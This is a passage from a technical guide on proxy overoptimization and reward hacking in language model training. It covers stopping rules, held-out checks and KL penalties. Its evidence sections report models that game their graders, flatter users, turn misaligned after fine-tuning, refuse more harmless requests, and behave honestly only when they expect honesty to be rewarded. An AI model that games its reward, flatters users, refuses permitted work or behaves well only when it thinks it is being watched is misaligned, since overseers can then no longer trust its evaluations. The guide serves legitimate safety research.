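where a is the variance of the target, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. The denominator is the variance of the proxy, and a + c is the covariance of proxy and target. A jointly normal proxy that starts out positively correlated with the target therefore keeps helping at any pressure. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the target falls by 0.25 per unit, but then the correlation was negative all along and a simple check would have revealed it.

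Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence does not change the outcome for light-tailed goals and errors. That holds for the jointly normal case they analyse, where they also assume that the target varies more than the error, but not for light tails in general. Suppose honesty is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge rates every answer exactly right except for one evasive kind, with an honesty between −2 and −1. On those answers its error is normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. The judge is unbiased at every level of honesty, and its ratings have a correlation of about 0.8 with honesty. Selecting above a threshold then gives:

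| Rating must exceed | Share of answers kept | Average honesty of kept answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 0.66 |
| 1 | 17% | 1.26 |
| 2 | 2.9% | 1.57 |
| 3 | 0.34% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.05% | −0.97 |

Average honesty rises, peaks and then falls well below its starting point, even though every error is normally distributed. Answers that truly deserve a 4 are so rare that evasive answers rated too highly by chance outnumber them by about 16 to 1. As the threshold rises further, average honesty approaches −1.

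Kwa and colleagues give a similar example in a footnote, where the noise affects average answers (V between −1 and 1). They state that the target returns to 0, but the normal tail formula gives a limit of 1, because the better answers in that range need less noise to pass. Selection stops helping in either case.

When errors are heavy-tailed, dependence between the error and the target can do even more harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the target, but a heavier tail where the target is lower. The average target value falls without limit as selection tightens. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case in which large errors accompany small target values, and the target falls to its minimum. It fell faster with a somewhat lighter, though still heavy, tail, so the weight of the tail alone does not predict the damage.

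El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated how such dependence might arise. A recommendation algorithm shifted its users' tastes towards whatever it had already shown them, and the measure used to choose the algorithm underestimated this effect. The measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. Among 100,000 candidate algorithms, the one that did best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best goal score was 56,539.

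### Features the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also fail without any randomness, by omitting something that matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a system that optimizes, under limited resources, a proxy covering only some of the attributes its designers value. Their example is a content recommender judged on the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a cap that represents users' limited attention. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, because the other two are harder to measure.

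Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16, and that no attribute can fall below zero. As the recommender shifts attention evenly towards the first two, the total rises to its maximum of 20, when all four equal 5, then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being reach zero. The proxy, revenue plus engagement, rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to 14.1.

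An optimizer that converges drives every attribute its proxy omits to its minimum, because preserving those attributes does not raise the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove exactly when this must lead to a bad outcome. The condition is, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If an omitted attribute can also fall far enough, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually takes total value below any given level. This typically happens because each attribute has diminishing returns.

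The initial rise also depends on each attribute's sensitivity, which is the value gained per unit of resources spent on it. In the example, revenue and engagement start with seven times the sensitivity of the other two attributes, so shifting attention towards them increases total value until all four sensitivities are equal. In general, if the proxy consists of the most sensitive attributes and the optimizer wastes no resources, a small enough optimization step always increases total value. The designers can then choose a new proxy and repeat. An optimizer that wastes resources can do harm at once, and in the worst case the best policy is to switch it off immediately.

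### Restricting the set of policies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell limit how far the optimizer goes, but another option is to limit which policies it can choose. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable on a set of policies if switching to a policy with a higher proxy score never lowers the true reward.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must definitely clean or definitely skip each room. If the robot may also act at random, the second proxy is hackable too, because it scores a 10% chance of cleaning the attic, worth 0.1 to the owner, above cleaning the kitchen for certain,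 worth 1.

Randomness lets a policy vary continuously, and its expected reward is linear in how often it takes each action in each situation. If two rewards favour different directions in the space of these frequencies, and the policy can move in every direction, some small move raises one reward and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that on any set of policies with some volume, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or treat them all as equal. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't avoid this, because that set still has volume.

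On a finite set of policies, by contrast, a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists, provided the policies do not all lie on one line in that space. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition, which the original theorem left out. Choosing among five finished versions of the chatbot is a finite problem, while training its weights is close to a continuous one, so a proxy that is unsafe to train on may still be safe for choosing among the five. But the theorem only guarantees that such a proxy exists, not that the company's judge is one.

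*Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects unhackability as too restrictive and prefers guarantees that start from a proxy's correlation with the true reward. Skalse and colleagues agree that their definition of unhackability may be too strict, since a hackable proxy need not lead to harm in practice. They conclude that developers must prevent reward hacking by limiting either the set of policies or the optimization.

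### Conditions for a guaranteed gain

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives the most general case for partial optimization, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. However little information a proxy carries about the true reward, some proxy of that kind improves on the starting point if the optimizer's capabilities are limited enough. This only establishes that a suitable proxy and limit exist. For a proxy that a developer already has, any of these conditions is enough:

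- The error is light-tailed and independent of the target. More pressure then always helps, and there is no need to stop.
- Proxy and target are jointly normal with a positive correlation. The same holds, even if the error depends on the target.
- The proxy covers the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources, and the optimizer is efficient. A small enough step then helps.
- The optimizer leaves everything outside the proxy unchanged, and the proxy values the rest correctly. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain.
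- The set of policies is finite and the proxy never reverses the true ranking of any two of them.
- The error has a known range, and the proxy gains more than that range can account for.

The last condition is the easiest to apply. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* shows that if the error always lies in an interval of width M, the gap between average proxy and average target can change by at most M × √(KL/2). Suppose the honesty judge is never more than half a point off, so M = 1. At 0.08 nats the gap can change by at most 0.2 points, so if the average rating has risen by 0.5, average honesty has risen by at least 0.3. If the judge could be wrong by the full 10 points in either direction, M would be 20 and the limit would be 4 points. The average rating cannot rise that much at 0.08 nats, so the bound would not guarantee any gain in honesty.

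## Stopping early with a guarantee against decline

A bound on the proxy's error can confirm that a gain is real, but it does not determine when to stop training. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a stopping rule that provably keeps the target from falling. To use it, a developer needs an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the target. This angle comes from a geometric picture of reinforcement learning, which also explains why the target can fall even when the proxy has no random errors.

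### Policies as points and rewards as directions

A policy's state-action frequencies, also known as its occupancy measure, record how often it takes each action in each situation, or state. For state s and action a,

η(s, a) = Σ γ^t × P(the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t)

The sum runs over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, ..., and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. Multiplying each frequency by the reward for that state and action, then adding up the results, gives the policy's expected total reward.

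With the frequencies as coordinates, each policy is a point and each reward function is a direction, the one in which total reward rises fastest. The points that policies can reach form a convex shape with flat faces. Its corners are deterministic policies, and each face contains the policies that never take one particular action in one particular state.

Suppose the honesty chatbot can answer half the questions it gets. When it cannot answer, it either admits ignorance or guesses. When it can, it either answers plainly or opens with a stock declaration of its own honesty. Let x be the share of unanswerable questions on which it admits ignorance, and y the share of answerable ones on which it makes the declaration. Every policy is then a point in a square, with x on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical. The chatbot starts in the middle, at x = y = 0.5.

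Let the judge's average rating be 2x + y and the chatbot's average honesty be 3x − y, leaving out constants. The judge correctly rewards admissions of ignorance, but it also rewards the declarations, which slightly reduce honesty. The gradient of the proxy is (2, 1) and the gradient of the target is (3, −1), so the angle between them is 45°.

Training that raises the rating as fast as possible moves the chatbot right and up until it hits the right-hand wall at x = 1, y = 0.75. By then the rating and honesty have both risen by 1.25 points. The chatbot now admits ignorance every time, so it can raise the rating further only by making more declarations. Training then follows the wall up to the corner, where x and y are both 1, which raises the rating by 0.25 points and lowers honesty by 0.25 points.

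A wall does not always cause a decline. If declarations had slightly improved honesty, both scores would have kept rising after the turn. The target can fall only if the angle between it and the proxy is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the wall, which is about 27° here. So a proxy that points nearly the same way as the target is less likely to lead to a decline.

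Real problems have many more dimensions, and training meets one wall after another. Each turn takes it further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy rises less per unit of distance than before. To see why, suppose a later stretch of the path gained more per unit than the stretch before it. A straight line from the start of the earlier stretch to the end of the later one would then also gain more per unit than the earlier stretch did. The shape has no dents, so that line lies inside it, and training would have followed it instead. The risk of a decline therefore grows as optimization continues.

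### The stopping rule

Karwowski and colleagues measure the angle after removing the parts of each reward that cannot affect the choice of policy. In the example, adding a point to every answer to an unanswerable question does not affect how policies compare, so it does not change the angle. An angle of zero means the proxy and the target rank all policies identically.

The rule is to stop when the next step would gain less proxy reward per unit of distance than

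sin(θ) × the size of the proxy reward

where θ is the largest angle that the developer thinks possible. Distance means the straight-line distance between the two policies' state-action frequencies. The size of the proxy reward is the most that any step could gain per unit of distance, which happens when training moves straight along the proxy's direction.

The sine appears because the target falls when its angle to a step exceeds 90°. If the step makes an angle α with the proxy, its proxy gain is cos(α) times the maximum. The target may lie up to θ from the proxy on the side away from the step, so its angle to the step could be as large as α + θ. That sum exceeds 90° exactly when cos(α) < sin(θ).

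The test is exact because some target within the angle would fall if the gain is below the threshold, and none would otherwise. This holds only for angles up to 90°, not up to 180° as the paper states, because beyond 90° the target may fall from the first step. When the gains per unit of distance shrink along the path, the stopping point also has the best worst-case target value. The paper's pseudocode has the inequality reversed, so anyone who followed it literally would stop before the first step.

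Suppose three successive steps gain 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4 of the maximum per unit of distance. For an angle of 30° the threshold is 0.5, so training stops before the third step. For an angle of 10° it is 0.17, and training continues. The table gives the change in the worst possible target per unit of distance, as a share of the fastest rate at which that target could rise:

| Step | Proxy gain | Worst case within 30° | Worst case within 10° |
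|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | +0.87 | +0.98 |
| 2 | 0.8 | +0.39 | +0.68 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.11 | +0.23 |

In the square, moving along the wall gains 45% of the maximum. A developer who knew that the angle was at most 45° would have a threshold of 71%. Because 45% is below that threshold, the developer would stop at the wall, where honesty peaks.

### How often the target fell, and what stopping cost

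Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments: grids, grids with a cliff edge, branching trees, and environments with random transitions between up to 512 states. For each environment, they drew two random rewards, used one as the target, and blended the two in different proportions to get ten proxies at different angles to the target. They then computed the best policy for each proxy at increasing levels of optimization pressure, starting from nearly random behaviour.

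The target rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs. That figure includes very small declines and depends on the mix of proxies, some of which were close to the target, so it is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail. Proxies at larger angles to the target led to larger declines (correlation 0.29) and earlier peaks (−0.34), as the geometry predicts. The number of states had no significant effect, which gives some reason to expect the problem in larger environments too.

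With the stopping rule and the correct angle, the target never declined. The price was a large share of the target reward. The loss averaged between 10% and 44% depending on the environment, and about 26% over all runs. These are the losses for one of the two ways of varying the pressure, and the other gave nearly the same figures:

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss | Loss exceeded in a quarter of runs |
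|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% | 72% |
| Grid with a rewarded path | 41% | 36% | 70% |
| Plain grid | 29% | 21% | 46% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% | 36% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% | 15% |

(Another 320 runs gave no figure because the calculation was numerically unstable.)

The loss arises because the developer does not know where the target lies within the angle, and the rule stops training as soon as even one possible target would fall, though nearly all the others would still rise just past that point. In the square, if the target is equally likely to point in any direction within 45° of the proxy, continuing up the wall would improve it with a probability of about 80%, but the rule stops at the wall. Losses were smaller when the angle was small, because fewer targets were possible.

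Even in runs where the target would have declined, stopping early often gave up more improvement than the decline it prevented. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line to the loss in these runs, and it implies that stopping early beats full optimization only if the decline would have exceeded about 21% of the target's range. The fit is loose, explaining 23% of the variance, but it suggests that a developer who cares about average performance should tolerate modest declines. The stopping rule makes more sense when a decline would be much worse than a missed gain, as it might be for a safety property, and Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly for such cases.

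They also prove an upper limit on the loss, but it is too loose to be very useful. In the square it allows a loss of 3.2 points of honesty at the wall, although the starting policy was only 2 points short of the best possible one. The proof also assumes the whole path runs straight along the proxy's direction, which is true only until the first wall.

### If the angle is wrong

Overestimating the angle can only make training stop too soon, which gives up reward but keeps the guarantee. Underestimating it can remove the protection entirely. If the developer of the honesty chatbot believed the angle was at most 20°, the threshold would be 34%. The stretch along the wall, at 45%, would then pass, and honesty would fall exactly as it does with no rule.

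Karwowski and colleagues suggest two ways to estimate the angle. If the proxy is a learned reward model, the developer may be able to estimate its accuracy from the learning method and the amount of training data. If experts can judge the target at some cost, the developer can compare the proxy directly with their judgements.

The direct comparison can be very inaccurate. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) estimated distances between reward functions by sampling in a simulated robot-arm task. One reward ranked all policies exactly as the true one did, so its distance should have been 0, but the estimate was about 0.9, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 53°. A developer who relied on this estimate would stop training a perfect proxy once its gain fell below 80% of the maximum. The estimates put the rewards in the right order, so the method may still be useful for choosing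 between proxies.

A more basic difficulty is that the angle gives equal weight to every state and action, including those the current policy almost never reaches. A judge could agree with the experts on every conversation they check and still be at a large angle to the target, because its errors may lie in the rare answers that optimization favours. Assuming a small angle therefore means assuming that much of the problem is already solved.

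One response is to improve the proxy during training. The developer starts with a crude proxy, trains until the rule says to stop, then collects better information about the target to build a new proxy with a smaller angle, and continues. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this reaches the best policy for the target after finitely many updates, provided that the upper bound on the angle is always correct and shrinks towards zero, but they have not tested the method. Even developers who would not rely on the guarantee can use the rule to judge when more human judgement is worth collecting.

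### Why nobody has used it on language models

No one appears to have published a use of the angle rule on a language model. For a chatbot, the state is all the text so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (word fragments that a model reads and writes), there are about 10^470 possible replies of 100 tokens, so no one can list the state-action frequencies. Even in the small environments, Karwowski and colleagues could not follow the path of steepest ascent exactly and used approximations. A developer could estimate the distance between two policies from samples of their outputs, but Karwowski and colleagues warn that this may take a lot of computation and give noisy results.

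Language model training also differs from the idealized path because it adjusts the weights of a network, and a small change in the weights can move the frequencies in a direction quite different from steepest ascent. The gains per unit of distance may then not shrink steadily. The rule would still prevent a decline if the angle were right, but it might stop at a poor point when a better one lay further on.

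The closest later work, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026), also optimizes for the worst case, but replaces the angle with the correlation r between proxy and target on the states and actions that the reference policy visits. It trains the policy to do as well as possible on the worst target with that correlation, rather than stopping early. This training amounts to maximizing the proxy with a penalty on changes in the state-action frequencies.

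The two approaches are more alike than they look. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, and the weight of Liu and colleagues' penalty relative to the proxy, √(1 − r²)/r, is the tangent of that angle. The worst-case training objective that Karwowski and colleagues derived contains the same tangent. In practice, the approaches differ because Liu and colleagues weight each state by how often the reference policy visits it. This makes the correlation much easier to estimate, but their guarantee doesn't cover behaviour that the reference policy never shows.

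Liu and colleagues ran a small test with language models, in which a 70-million-parameter model supplied the proxy reward and an 8-billion-parameter model stood in for the target. Their method had the best worst-case reward, but this is weak evidence because the method optimizes worst-case reward. On the stand-in target, they claim only that the method stayed competitive with the alternatives.

They could not measure the correlation either. They tried several values and kept the one that produced the policy with the best worst-case reward, and they say that no principled way to choose it exists. In the language model test, the chosen correlation was 0.4, which corresponds to an angle of about 66°. At that angle, the stopping rule would end training as soon as the gain per unit of distance fell below 92% of its maximum, which in practice could mean stopping at the first wall.

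## Stopping when held-out safety measures part from the proxy

Nobody can calculate the quantities in the angle rule for a language model, but a developer can check whether the target is still improving by applying a held-out measure to checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved periodically during training.

### The procedure within one training run

1. Before training starts, choose the held-out measures and write down the stopping rule.
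2. Save a checkpoint at regular intervals, for instance after every 5% of the planned training.
3. Score each checkpoint on the proxy and on the held-out measures.
4. Compare the curves and stop training when they meet the rule's conditions.
5. Go back to an earlier checkpoint instead of keeping the last one.

Because of the last step, waiting for more evidence before stopping takes more computing time but does not make the final model worse. Most training runs mix the safety proxy with other rewards, which can also move the held-out measure. To tell which of them is responsible, the developer needs a control model trained for the same length of time without the proxy.

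A widening gap means the proxy score is rising faster than the held-out measure. This happens in nearly every run, because part of any rise in a noisy proxy is error. A gap alone is a reason to check more often and read some of the answers, but not to stop.

A plateau means the held-out measure has stopped rising while the proxy score keeps rising. Stopping is then usually right, because further optimization brings no visible benefit and may cause a decline too slow for the measure to detect. If the run also trains other skills, the developer can remove the proxy from the reward and continue training on the rest.

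A fall in the held-out measure while the proxy score rises is the sign of overoptimization. If the fall is larger than noise can explain, the developer should stop optimizing and return to a checkpoint from before the fall.

### An explicit rule

One reasonable rule is to stop if the held-out score is more than two standard errors below its best value at two checks in a row, or if six checks pass without a new best. The developer then returns to the earliest checkpoint whose score is within two standard errors of the best, because the held-out measure cannot reliably distinguish these checkpoints and the earliest has had the least optimization pressure. The standard error in both cases is that of the difference between two checkpoints' held-out scores.

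Suppose the company tests its honesty chatbot on 400 held-out items, with a margin of 2.8 points:

| Check | Judge's rating | Held-out pass rate | Points below the best so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 70% | – |
| 1 | 5.9 | 75% | – |
| 2 | 6.6 | 79% | – |
| 3 | 7.2 | 81% | – |
| 4 | 7.7 | 82% | – |
| 5 | 8.1 | 81% | 1 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 78% | 4 |
| 7 | 8.6 | 77% | 5 |

Training stops at check 7, and the company goes back to checkpoint 3. With a margin of 5.7 points, neither check 6 nor check 7 would have counted as a fall, so training would have continued.

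### How large the noise is

If a checkpoint passes 80% of n items, the standard error of its pass rate is √(0.8 × 0.2/n), or 2 points for 400 items. The difference between two checkpoints tested on separate sets of 400 items has a standard error √2 times as large, about 2.8 points, so a margin of two standard errors is about 5.7 points. Reducing that margin to 2 points takes about 3,200 items per checkpoint. Even then, if the true fall is 2 points, the measured fall would exceed the margin only about half the time. Catching it 80% of the time takes about 6,500 items per checkpoint.

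Scoring every checkpoint on the same items reduces these numbers a lot, because an item that is hard for one checkpoint is usually hard for the next, so that part of the noise cancels. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the sample-size formula for such paired comparisons. For pass/fail items, only those whose result changed affect the comparison. If 8% of the items change between two checkpoints, the standard error of the difference on 400 items is √(0.08/400), or 1.4 points, which gives the margin of 2.8 points used above. Detecting a 2-point fall then takes 800 items instead of 3,200.

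On 800 items, a 2-point fall might consist of 40 items that went from pass to fail and 24 that went the other way. If nothing had really changed, the difference between these two counts would have a standard deviation of √64 = 8, so a difference of 16 is two standard deviations. This is McNemar's test, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends for paired pass/fail results. The guide also cites a worked example of Miller's in which sampling more answers to each question reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%.

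The margin often needs to be wider. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. A standard error that is 50% too small needs doubling, which would turn 2.8 points back into 5.7. One cause is that test items often come in groups. If the 400 items are 100 questions in four paraphrases each, and the paraphrases mostly pass or fail together, they carry little more information than 100 items. The same paper treats each question as a unit and runs a null test on two samples from one unchanged model. A developer can run a similar test by scoring one checkpoint twice. If the two scores often differ by more than the margin, the margin is too small.

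The calculations above compare two checkpoints, but a run may produce twenty. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends paired comparison to any number of models tested on the same questions.

### Waiting period and frequency of checks

In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a simulator of a cloud platform to test a rule that stops a run after two consecutive falls in its held-out score, however small, and keeps the best checkpoint. In 60% of the simulated reinforcement learning runs, the held-out score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined. In the other 40%, it rose until the end.

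| Rule | Overoptimizing runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive held-out falls | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Stop every run at a fixed point | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |

The training loss is a poor guide because it levels off at about the same time in both kinds of run. The held-out rule does so well partly because the simulated curves have the shape it is designed to detect. No healthy run in the simulator has a flat held-out curve, and the rule would do much worse on one. If the noise at each check is independent, any three successive scores on a flat curve have a one in six chance of being in descending order, and the chance of this happening at least once in eight checks is about two in three. The two-standard-error margin reduces the chance of a false alarm over eight checks to below 10%. Stopping on a flat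 curve does little harm, but a developer who mistakes the flat curve for a decline may throw away a good proxy.

The simulation also shows that the waiting period and the interval between checks have to be set together. With checks after every 15% of training, a rule that required four consecutive falls stopped almost no runs, because a run that peaks at 55% has only three checks left. Checking every 5% saved 24% of the planned computing time, while checking every 30% saved less than 1%.

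### Why the best checkpoint's score is too high

Picking the checkpoint with the highest held-out score selects partly for luck. Suppose eight checkpoints all have a true pass rate of 80%, and the company tests each on its own set of 400 items. The highest score will average about 82.8%. If it tests all eight on the same 400 items, and any two checkpoints get different results on 8% of them, the highest score will average about 81.4%, because much of the luck is shared.

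A lucky best score also affects the stopping rule, because it makes ordinary later scores look like a fall. The waiting period does not help, because every later check is compared with the same inflated best score. The remedy is to retest the chosen checkpoint on items not used to choose it and to report that score. The bias is even larger if a developer reuses one held-out set to choose among many runs.

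### What makes a held-out measure informative

A held-out measure can reveal overoptimization only if its errors differ from the proxy's. Suppose the judge's rating rises by 2 points while the chatbot's honesty falls by 1, so the judge's error grows by 3. If the held-out measure shares a fraction c of that error, its score changes by −1 + 3c, so it also rises if c is more than a third. A second judge built from the same model, with a slightly different prompt, could easily share that much.

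*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more careful design. One model grades answers against a rubric during training, and a panel of three models from different companies grades the same answers for evaluation only. The panel counts a criterion as met only if all three models agree. This distinguishes real improvement from gains that exploit the training grader's weaknesses. But because the panel uses the same prompts and rubrics as the training grader, it will also reward the wrong thing if a rubric does.

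Even an accurate held-out measure is no help if it measures the wrong behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model agree with almost anything users said, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert recounts OpenAI's explanation in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*. The training had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which overpowered the main rewards. The offline benchmarks looked good, and users in a trial preferred the new model. Some expert testers thought it "felt off", but OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy. The user trial was an especially weak check because users who like flattery will reward it both in their ratings and in the trial.

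The best held-out measures collect evidence differently from the proxy. For a chatbot trained on a judge's ratings, this could mean running MASK or having experts read a sample of conversations.

### Evidence from training on preferences

The clearest evidence of a peak within a training run comes from experiments with a gold reward model. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to summarize Reddit posts, using methods that learn directly from pairs of better and worse answers. The gold model labelled the pairs and then judged how often the trained model's summaries beat the better ones in the data. With a weak penalty on divergence, most methods reached their best win rate 30% to 40% of the way through the first of two planned passes over the data, then declined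 while the KL divergence kept growing. Stopping at the peak would have produced a better model than completing both passes.

Nguyen and colleagues also developed a method in which training levels off without an evaluation set. It weights each training pair by how much more or less likely the current model is to write those answers than the reference policy was. As the model moves away from the answers in the data, most of the weights shrink and training slows. With a weak penalty, it settled at a KL divergence of about 30 nats (√KL ≈ 5.5) and did not decline. The stopping point still depended on the strength of the penalty, and a cap on the weights changed the KL and win rate, so a developer would need a held-out measure to choose these settings.

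### Evidence from fine-tuning on insecure code

Training a model to write insecure code can make it express violent or deceptive intentions in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested whether stopping early prevents it. They fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, with control versions trained on secure code, and saved about eight checkpoints per run. At each checkpoint they measured how much of the insecure-coding skill the model had learned and had it complete 240 neutral sentences three times each. Another model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10.

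Misalignment appeared in 7 of the 23 runs. For each of these, Schreiber and Goldstein found the latest checkpoint that was not significantly worse than its control. These checkpoints had learned 93% of the coding skill on average, with at least 90% in five runs and 75% and 87% in the other two.

The models in this experiment were trained on a task, not a safety proxy, so the result shows that a harmful side effect can appear later than the intended skill. It does not show that a safety score and safe behaviour diverge at a detectable point. The delay also depends on the task. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned the models on reckless medical advice instead, misalignment appeared early, and in none of 11 runs could early stopping avoid it while keeping 90% of the training progress. Medical advice that endangers patients is much closer to what the alignment test measures than the first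 task was. A safety proxy is closer still to its target, so the medical result is more worrying for developers who train on safety scores.

Their criterion for a safe checkpoint is also weak, because a large difference may not be statistically significant if the test is noisy. At the end of training, one run of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was 0.99 points worse than its control and counted as unaffected (p = 0.051), while a run of a larger Qwen model was 1.02 points worse and counted as misaligned (p < 0.001). A better criterion is an equivalence test, in which the developer decides in advance how large a difference is acceptable and continues only if the data rule out a larger one.

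Some models became less truthful on a standard benchmark without becoming misaligned on the sentence test, and only 5 of 15 affected cases showed both problems. A developer who watched only one of the two measures would have missed some of the damage.

### Evidence from training on beneficial traits

Optimizing a safety proxy can also improve many separate measures at once. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (OpenAI, 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with invented conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. Each conversation had a rubric that determined the reward. They trained a control model for the same amount on ordinary data only.

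The trained model scored 0.61 on new conversations of the same kind, compared with 0.41 for the control. It also did better than the control on 44 of 53 evaluations that others had built separately, with an average gain of 9.1 points over all 53. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. A model trained on the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness showed no such gains on a representative set of evaluations, so the gains came from the reward and not from the topics.

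A developer watching these measures would have had little reason to stop. The experiment doesn't show how much further the training could go, because the measures had not declined when it ended. Some of the change was not clearly good. On the alignment evaluations, the model refused 23.9% of requests, compared with 13.2% for the control, and in everyday chat its refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Refusals do not explain most of the gains, since the model also did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only questions that both models answered. But a safety score that rises together with refusals in ordinary chat is an early sign of the overcautious behaviour Lambert describes, so the held-out measures should include the refusal rate on harmless requests.

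Across a range of OpenAI's models, the average correlation between pairs of alignment evaluations was only about 0.1. Results on one evaluation therefore predict little about results on the others, so a developer needs several, but using several produces more false alarms. With 53 unchanged measures, each with about a 2% chance of appearing to fall by two standard errors, about one will appear to fall that much at every check. Requiring two falls in a row removes most of these false alarms.

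### Warning signs that need no held-out labels

Good held-out measures are expensive, so developers also look for signs of trouble that they can calculate at every checkpoint without judging any answers.

KL divergence is the warning sign that takes the least computation to track. After a sudden jump, the developer can read the answers whose probability has risen most. The jump may come from a harmless change of style, and some ways of gaming the proxy cause no jump, so KL divergence is more useful for deciding when to inspect the answers than when to stop training.

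Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use a reward model that compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, keeping mainly what predicts human preference. They fit a normal distribution to these numbers for answers from the reference policy, then flag any new answer that falls farther from the centre than 99% of that distribution. The share of flagged answers should start near 1%, and a rise during training suggests that the policy is exploiting the reward model. In tests with 4 language models and 15 datasets, answers that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model consistently appeared as outliers. However, the method would miss an answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model if its numbers were not unusual.

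Other signals come from inside the model being trained. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) tracked an internal feature associated with a "toxic persona" in models fine-tuned on mixtures of good and bad data. The feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while misalignment was still 0% on the tests. With more bad data, the tests began to detect misalignment too. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a similar check, run at every checkpoint, that measures how far the model's average activations on 115 neutral prompts have drifted along a few directions associated with traits.

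A model's ability to predict its grader's decisions may also be a warning sign. In the experiments of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), visible reward hacking appeared only in models that could predict, when probed, what the proxy would accept or reject. A developer could test for this ability before any cheating is visible, although a model may have it without exploiting the grader.

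These signals can shift before behavioural test results do, but each detects only the kind of change researchers designed it to find. A developer who uses one as a reason to stop still has to check it against the held-out measures. Putting a signal into the reward turns it into another proxy.

### What no held-out measure can catch

Tests of ordinary size usually miss rare failures. If a checkpoint passes all 400 items in a test, the developer can be 95% confident only that its failure rate on such items is below about 0.75%. For a chatbot with a million conversations a day, that rate would allow up to about 7,500 failures daily.

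Some failures appear only in conditions that the test leaves out. Schreiber and Goldstein gave their early-stopped models system prompts that encouraged bad behaviour. Under three of these prompts, the early-stopped Qwen model, which had passed the ordinary test, gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained version and 21% to 27% for the control. Stopping early had mostly hidden the misalignment in that model, but seems to have prevented much of it in a DeepSeek model. The ordinary test did not distinguish the two cases.

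A model may also behave well because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested this on an early and a late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The experimenters trained copies of each checkpoint on invented documents stating either that graders reward completing the task or that they reward honesty. The early checkpoint broke its promises much less often after training on either set of documents. The late checkpoint broke its promises about 87% of the time after training on the task-completion documents and 9% of the time after training on the honesty documents. It could therefore score well on a held-out honesty test that it recognized as one, and the score would be weak evidence of how it behaves when it expects a different reward.

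## KL penalties and divergence budgets in training

A developer can use held-out checks to decide when to stop a training run. A KL penalty instead builds the limit into the training objective, so the run settles at some distance from the reference policy without being stopped. The developer still has to choose how strong the penalty is, or how far the policy may move from the reference.

### The objective and its solution

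With a penalty, training maximizes

average proxy reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β is in effect the price, in units of reward, of one nat of divergence. The best policy under this objective has an exact formula. For a response y with proxy reward r(y),

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

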